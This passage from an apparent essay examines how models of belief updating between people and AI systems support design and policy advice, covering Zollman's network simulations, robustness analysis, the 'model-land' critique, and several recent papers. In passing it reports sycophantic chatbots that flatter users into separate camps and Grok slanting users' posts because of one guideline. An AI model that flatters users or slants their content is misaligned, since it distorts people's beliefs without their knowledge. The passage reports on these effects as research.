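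Writing a model down also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in a verbal argument. Someone might recommend the halfway design because it is gentler and should therefore leave more disagreement intact, but this reasoning depends on the assumption that people like Ana would otherwise listen to the mean. If she would ignore the mean, only the gentler message would change her mind.

The developer could therefore tell people whose views are far from the mean what the mean is, and record whether they move towards it. If they do, as under averaging and anchored averaging, the halfway design preserves at least as much diversity as stating the mean. If they stay where they are or move away, as under bounded confidence and repulsion, stating the mean preserves more. The developer can't distinguish averaging from anchored averaging with one message, but doesn't need to in order to choose between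 these designs.

### A result that holds only when learning is hard

Advice about real communities needs more support than a single simulation run. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations suggesting that scientists sometimes do better if they communicate less. His simulated researchers choose between a treatment that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 50.1 per cent, without knowing which is better. In each round, each researcher tries her preferred treatment 1,000 times, sees her contacts' results and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If all the researchers are in contact with each other, a series of unlucky results can lead the whole group to abandon the better treatment, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each researcher has only two contacts, there is a greater chance that a few will keep trying the better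 treatment.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it in 99.12 per cent of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Less communication helped noticeably only when groups were small, each round produced little data, or the treatments were almost equally good.

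The paper's preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), concludes that only robust results should generate advice for the real world, and that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version says, more cautiously, that a result deserves further investigation if it is reasonably robust or if there is good reason to think its conditions hold in reality. It also says that the new simulations somewhat lower confidence in Zollman's effect.

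The cautious version is easier to defend. The effect never reversed in the new simulations of Zollman's model, and the share of settings in which it appears is not the probability that a real community has those settings. Researchers settle easy questions quickly, so the questions still under debate may be harder than average. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then, there are better remedies than withholding data. Researchers could keep testing both treatments, or demand more evidence before dropping one. Similarly, a shared AI could keep reporting what remains untested about an unpopular option.

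### Whether agreement among models is evidence

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that if several models with different false assumptions give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Michael Weisberg argued in 2006 that comparing models in this way, called robustness analysis, can give a result some confirmation even without direct data. A standard example is the Volterra principle, that a poison harmful to both predators and prey increases the relative abundance of prey. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman derived it from models with different equations for hunting and breeding, with and without random variation.

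Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that robustness analysis is a method of discovery and that philosophers have greatly exaggerated its power to confirm. They object that some false assumptions always remain, so agreement among models can't establish that they describe a real cause. They also object that the models are rarely independent. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2022) supports this second objection, arguing that the supposedly separate predator-prey models amount to one general model. The three updating rules aren't independent either. Averaging is anchored averaging with an anchor weight of zero, and the repulsion rule becomes averaging when γ is zero, so the rules agree partly because they share a formula.

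Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer the first objection by pointing out that only reality itself contains no false assumptions. If one false assumption were enough to disqualify a model, no model could represent a cause. They agree that robustness is no substitute for data, but claim that it makes the inference from assumptions to conclusion more reliable, provided that the substantial assumptions, those about the causes at work, are reasonably realistic. Other assumptions only make the mathematics tractable. In geographical economics, for example, firms cluster together when transport is cheap enough (and some other conditions hold), whether the model assumes that transport cost rises linearly with distance or that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way.

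This defence helps co-evolution modellers less than it helps economists who study transport costs. Modellers assume that everyone updates at the same moment because it is convenient, and a prediction that holds without that assumption becomes more credible. But the updating rule is an assumption about what causes beliefs to change. If diversity survives under anchored averaging whatever the order of conversations, that is a reason to expect anchored people to remain diverse, but not a reason to think that people are anchored.

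### Leaving model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives a more practical warning. Model-land is a hypothetical world where researchers judge simulations against other simulations and treat an outcome's frequency in a simulation as its real probability. Events that the model can't represent then have a probability of zero. The paper's example is the models that central banks used before the 2007–8 crisis, which left out the financial sector and so may have ruled out a banking collapse.

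They describe two ways to get from a model's results to conclusions about the real world. For "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can make many predictions and compare each with what happens. For "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes too late or only once, so experts have to judge how far reality may depart from the model and state that judgment openly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its experts gave about a two-thirds chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall within the range that covered 90 per cent of the model results, which raised the probability of an outcome outside that range from a tenth to about a third.

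Some predictions about human-AI co-evolution can be checked quickly, like weather forecasts. A developer that releases a new version every few months could forecast how a panel of users will answer the same opinion questions a month later, and learn from its errors. Predicting lock-in over decades is more like predicting climate. Climate scientists can test their models against a long record of past climate, but experts on lock-in would have less evidence, because millions of people have used chatbots only since late 2022.

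A more detailed simulation would not necessarily help. Thompson and Smith warn that added detail can make a model less accurate, and that even the best available model may not be good enough for a given decision. Their work with humanitarian agencies suggests that it is better to judge a model by whether its forecasts are reliable enough for the decision at hand. Forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable enough several days ahead for the agencies to act on them. For other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect that forecasts will sometimes contain almost no useful information, in which case they would tell the agencies to decide on other grounds.

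### What modellers recommend

The recommendations in recent papers don't always follow from their models. Wu and colleagues propose education that keeps people reasoning for themselves, curation of training data, and AI models that cope better with synthetic text. In their equations the last of these lowers data quality in the long run. The first two raise it, but for a dubious reason. If A is the amount of AI content, long-run data quality is

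- Q = (f × β × A − r_M) / e

Here β is the contamination caused by each unit of AI content, and in the long run A doesn't depend on β. The formula therefore implies that data gets better when each unit of AI content contaminates it more, so the formula isn't evidence for curation. Education and curation may still be sensible, but they need support from other evidence.

Qiu and colleagues claim that personalizing AI would merely replace one echo chamber for all users with a small one for each. Their own threshold for lock-in suggests a larger benefit, because with one user per AI, lock-in occurs only if at least one of the two gives the other's claims more than face-value weight. The sycophancy model of Chandra and colleagues better supports the warning about small echo chambers, because in it private chatbots that flatter their users split them into camps. A developer considering personalization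 would therefore need to know whether the assistant mainly pools other people's beliefs or agrees with its own user.

Biased assimilation and the physicists' model of delusion also support Chandra and colleagues' advice to reduce sycophancy, because both predict that constant agreement is harmful. Repulsion by distance is the exception, because under that rule agreement protects people from messages that would repel them, but experiments have found little repulsion.

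Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that European Union law may not address AI systems that slant users' posts. They think it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test for such slants, and unlikely that a slant would count as a systemic risk under it. Their case for auditing is strong because it doesn't depend on how people update their beliefs. They measured the slants directly, and they traced Grok's bias to one guideline by removing it. However, the claim that small slants grow into large shifts in opinion depends on the updating rule. In their formula for equally stubborn people, the final shift exceeds the effect of a single edit only if the anchor weight is below about a half. A regulator could require audits now, but would need to measure that weight before assuming that opinion will shift by several times the measured slant.

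Keijzer and Mäs propose computational "crash-tests", in which developers simulate a new communication technology in models calibrated with data before releasing it. Passing such a test is meaningless if the model's updating rule doesn't match how people respond. For instance, the calibrated filter-bubble simulation favoured less personalization with the estimates from one Dutch study, but the second study's estimates don't rule out the opposite forecast. A failure is more useful, because if a design polarizes people under a rule that experiments haven't excluded, the developer has a reason to test it on a small group first.

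Han and colleagues mostly recommend research, and their models are adequate for that purpose. They value highly stylized models for the intuition they provide, but acknowledge that some results depend on how people adapt. They want modellers to learn from experiments and from A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product.

### Decisions that don't require a forecast

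Developers cannot use these models to predict when lock-in will happen, because the models don't specify how long a round lasts. If people give a weight of 0.01 to an AI with fixed beliefs, the gap between their beliefs and the AI's halves in 69 rounds, which is about ten weeks if a round is a day and nearly six years if it is a month. Exact thresholds are also unreliable, because the share of committed speakers needed to overturn a convention ranges from 0.3 to 40 per cent across the models of human groups described earlier. A limit of 25 per cent on posts by AI agents would therefore have little basis.

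Models can help a developer find an option that is acceptable under every rule it considers plausible. Suppose it wants retained diversity to stay between 75 and 110 per cent. In the long run, neither design achieves this under all four rules. But if the AI meets each person halfway only once, retained diversity right after that message is 81 per cent under averaging, anchored averaging and bounded confidence, and about 95 per cent under repulsion. Under biased assimilation with b = 2, which wasn't on the original list, it is 108 per cent. Stating the mean once gives a wider range, from 64 per cent under averaging to 119 per cent under repulsion.

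Limiting repetition works here because it limits how far anyone can move in any direction. This is a drawback if the AI has something useful to say. A sixth rule also might not fit the pattern, and the AI would have to present the midpoint as a suggestion, not as the town's average.

Models can also show what to monitor after release. The developer should pay particular attention to users whose views are furthest from the AI's, because predictions for them differ most between the updating rules. It should also measure the same people's views after several messages to see whether they keep moving. The developer can decide when to stop without a model. Before the launch, it could ask the townspeople how large a shift in their views they would accept, and agree to withdraw the AI if the shift exceeds that.
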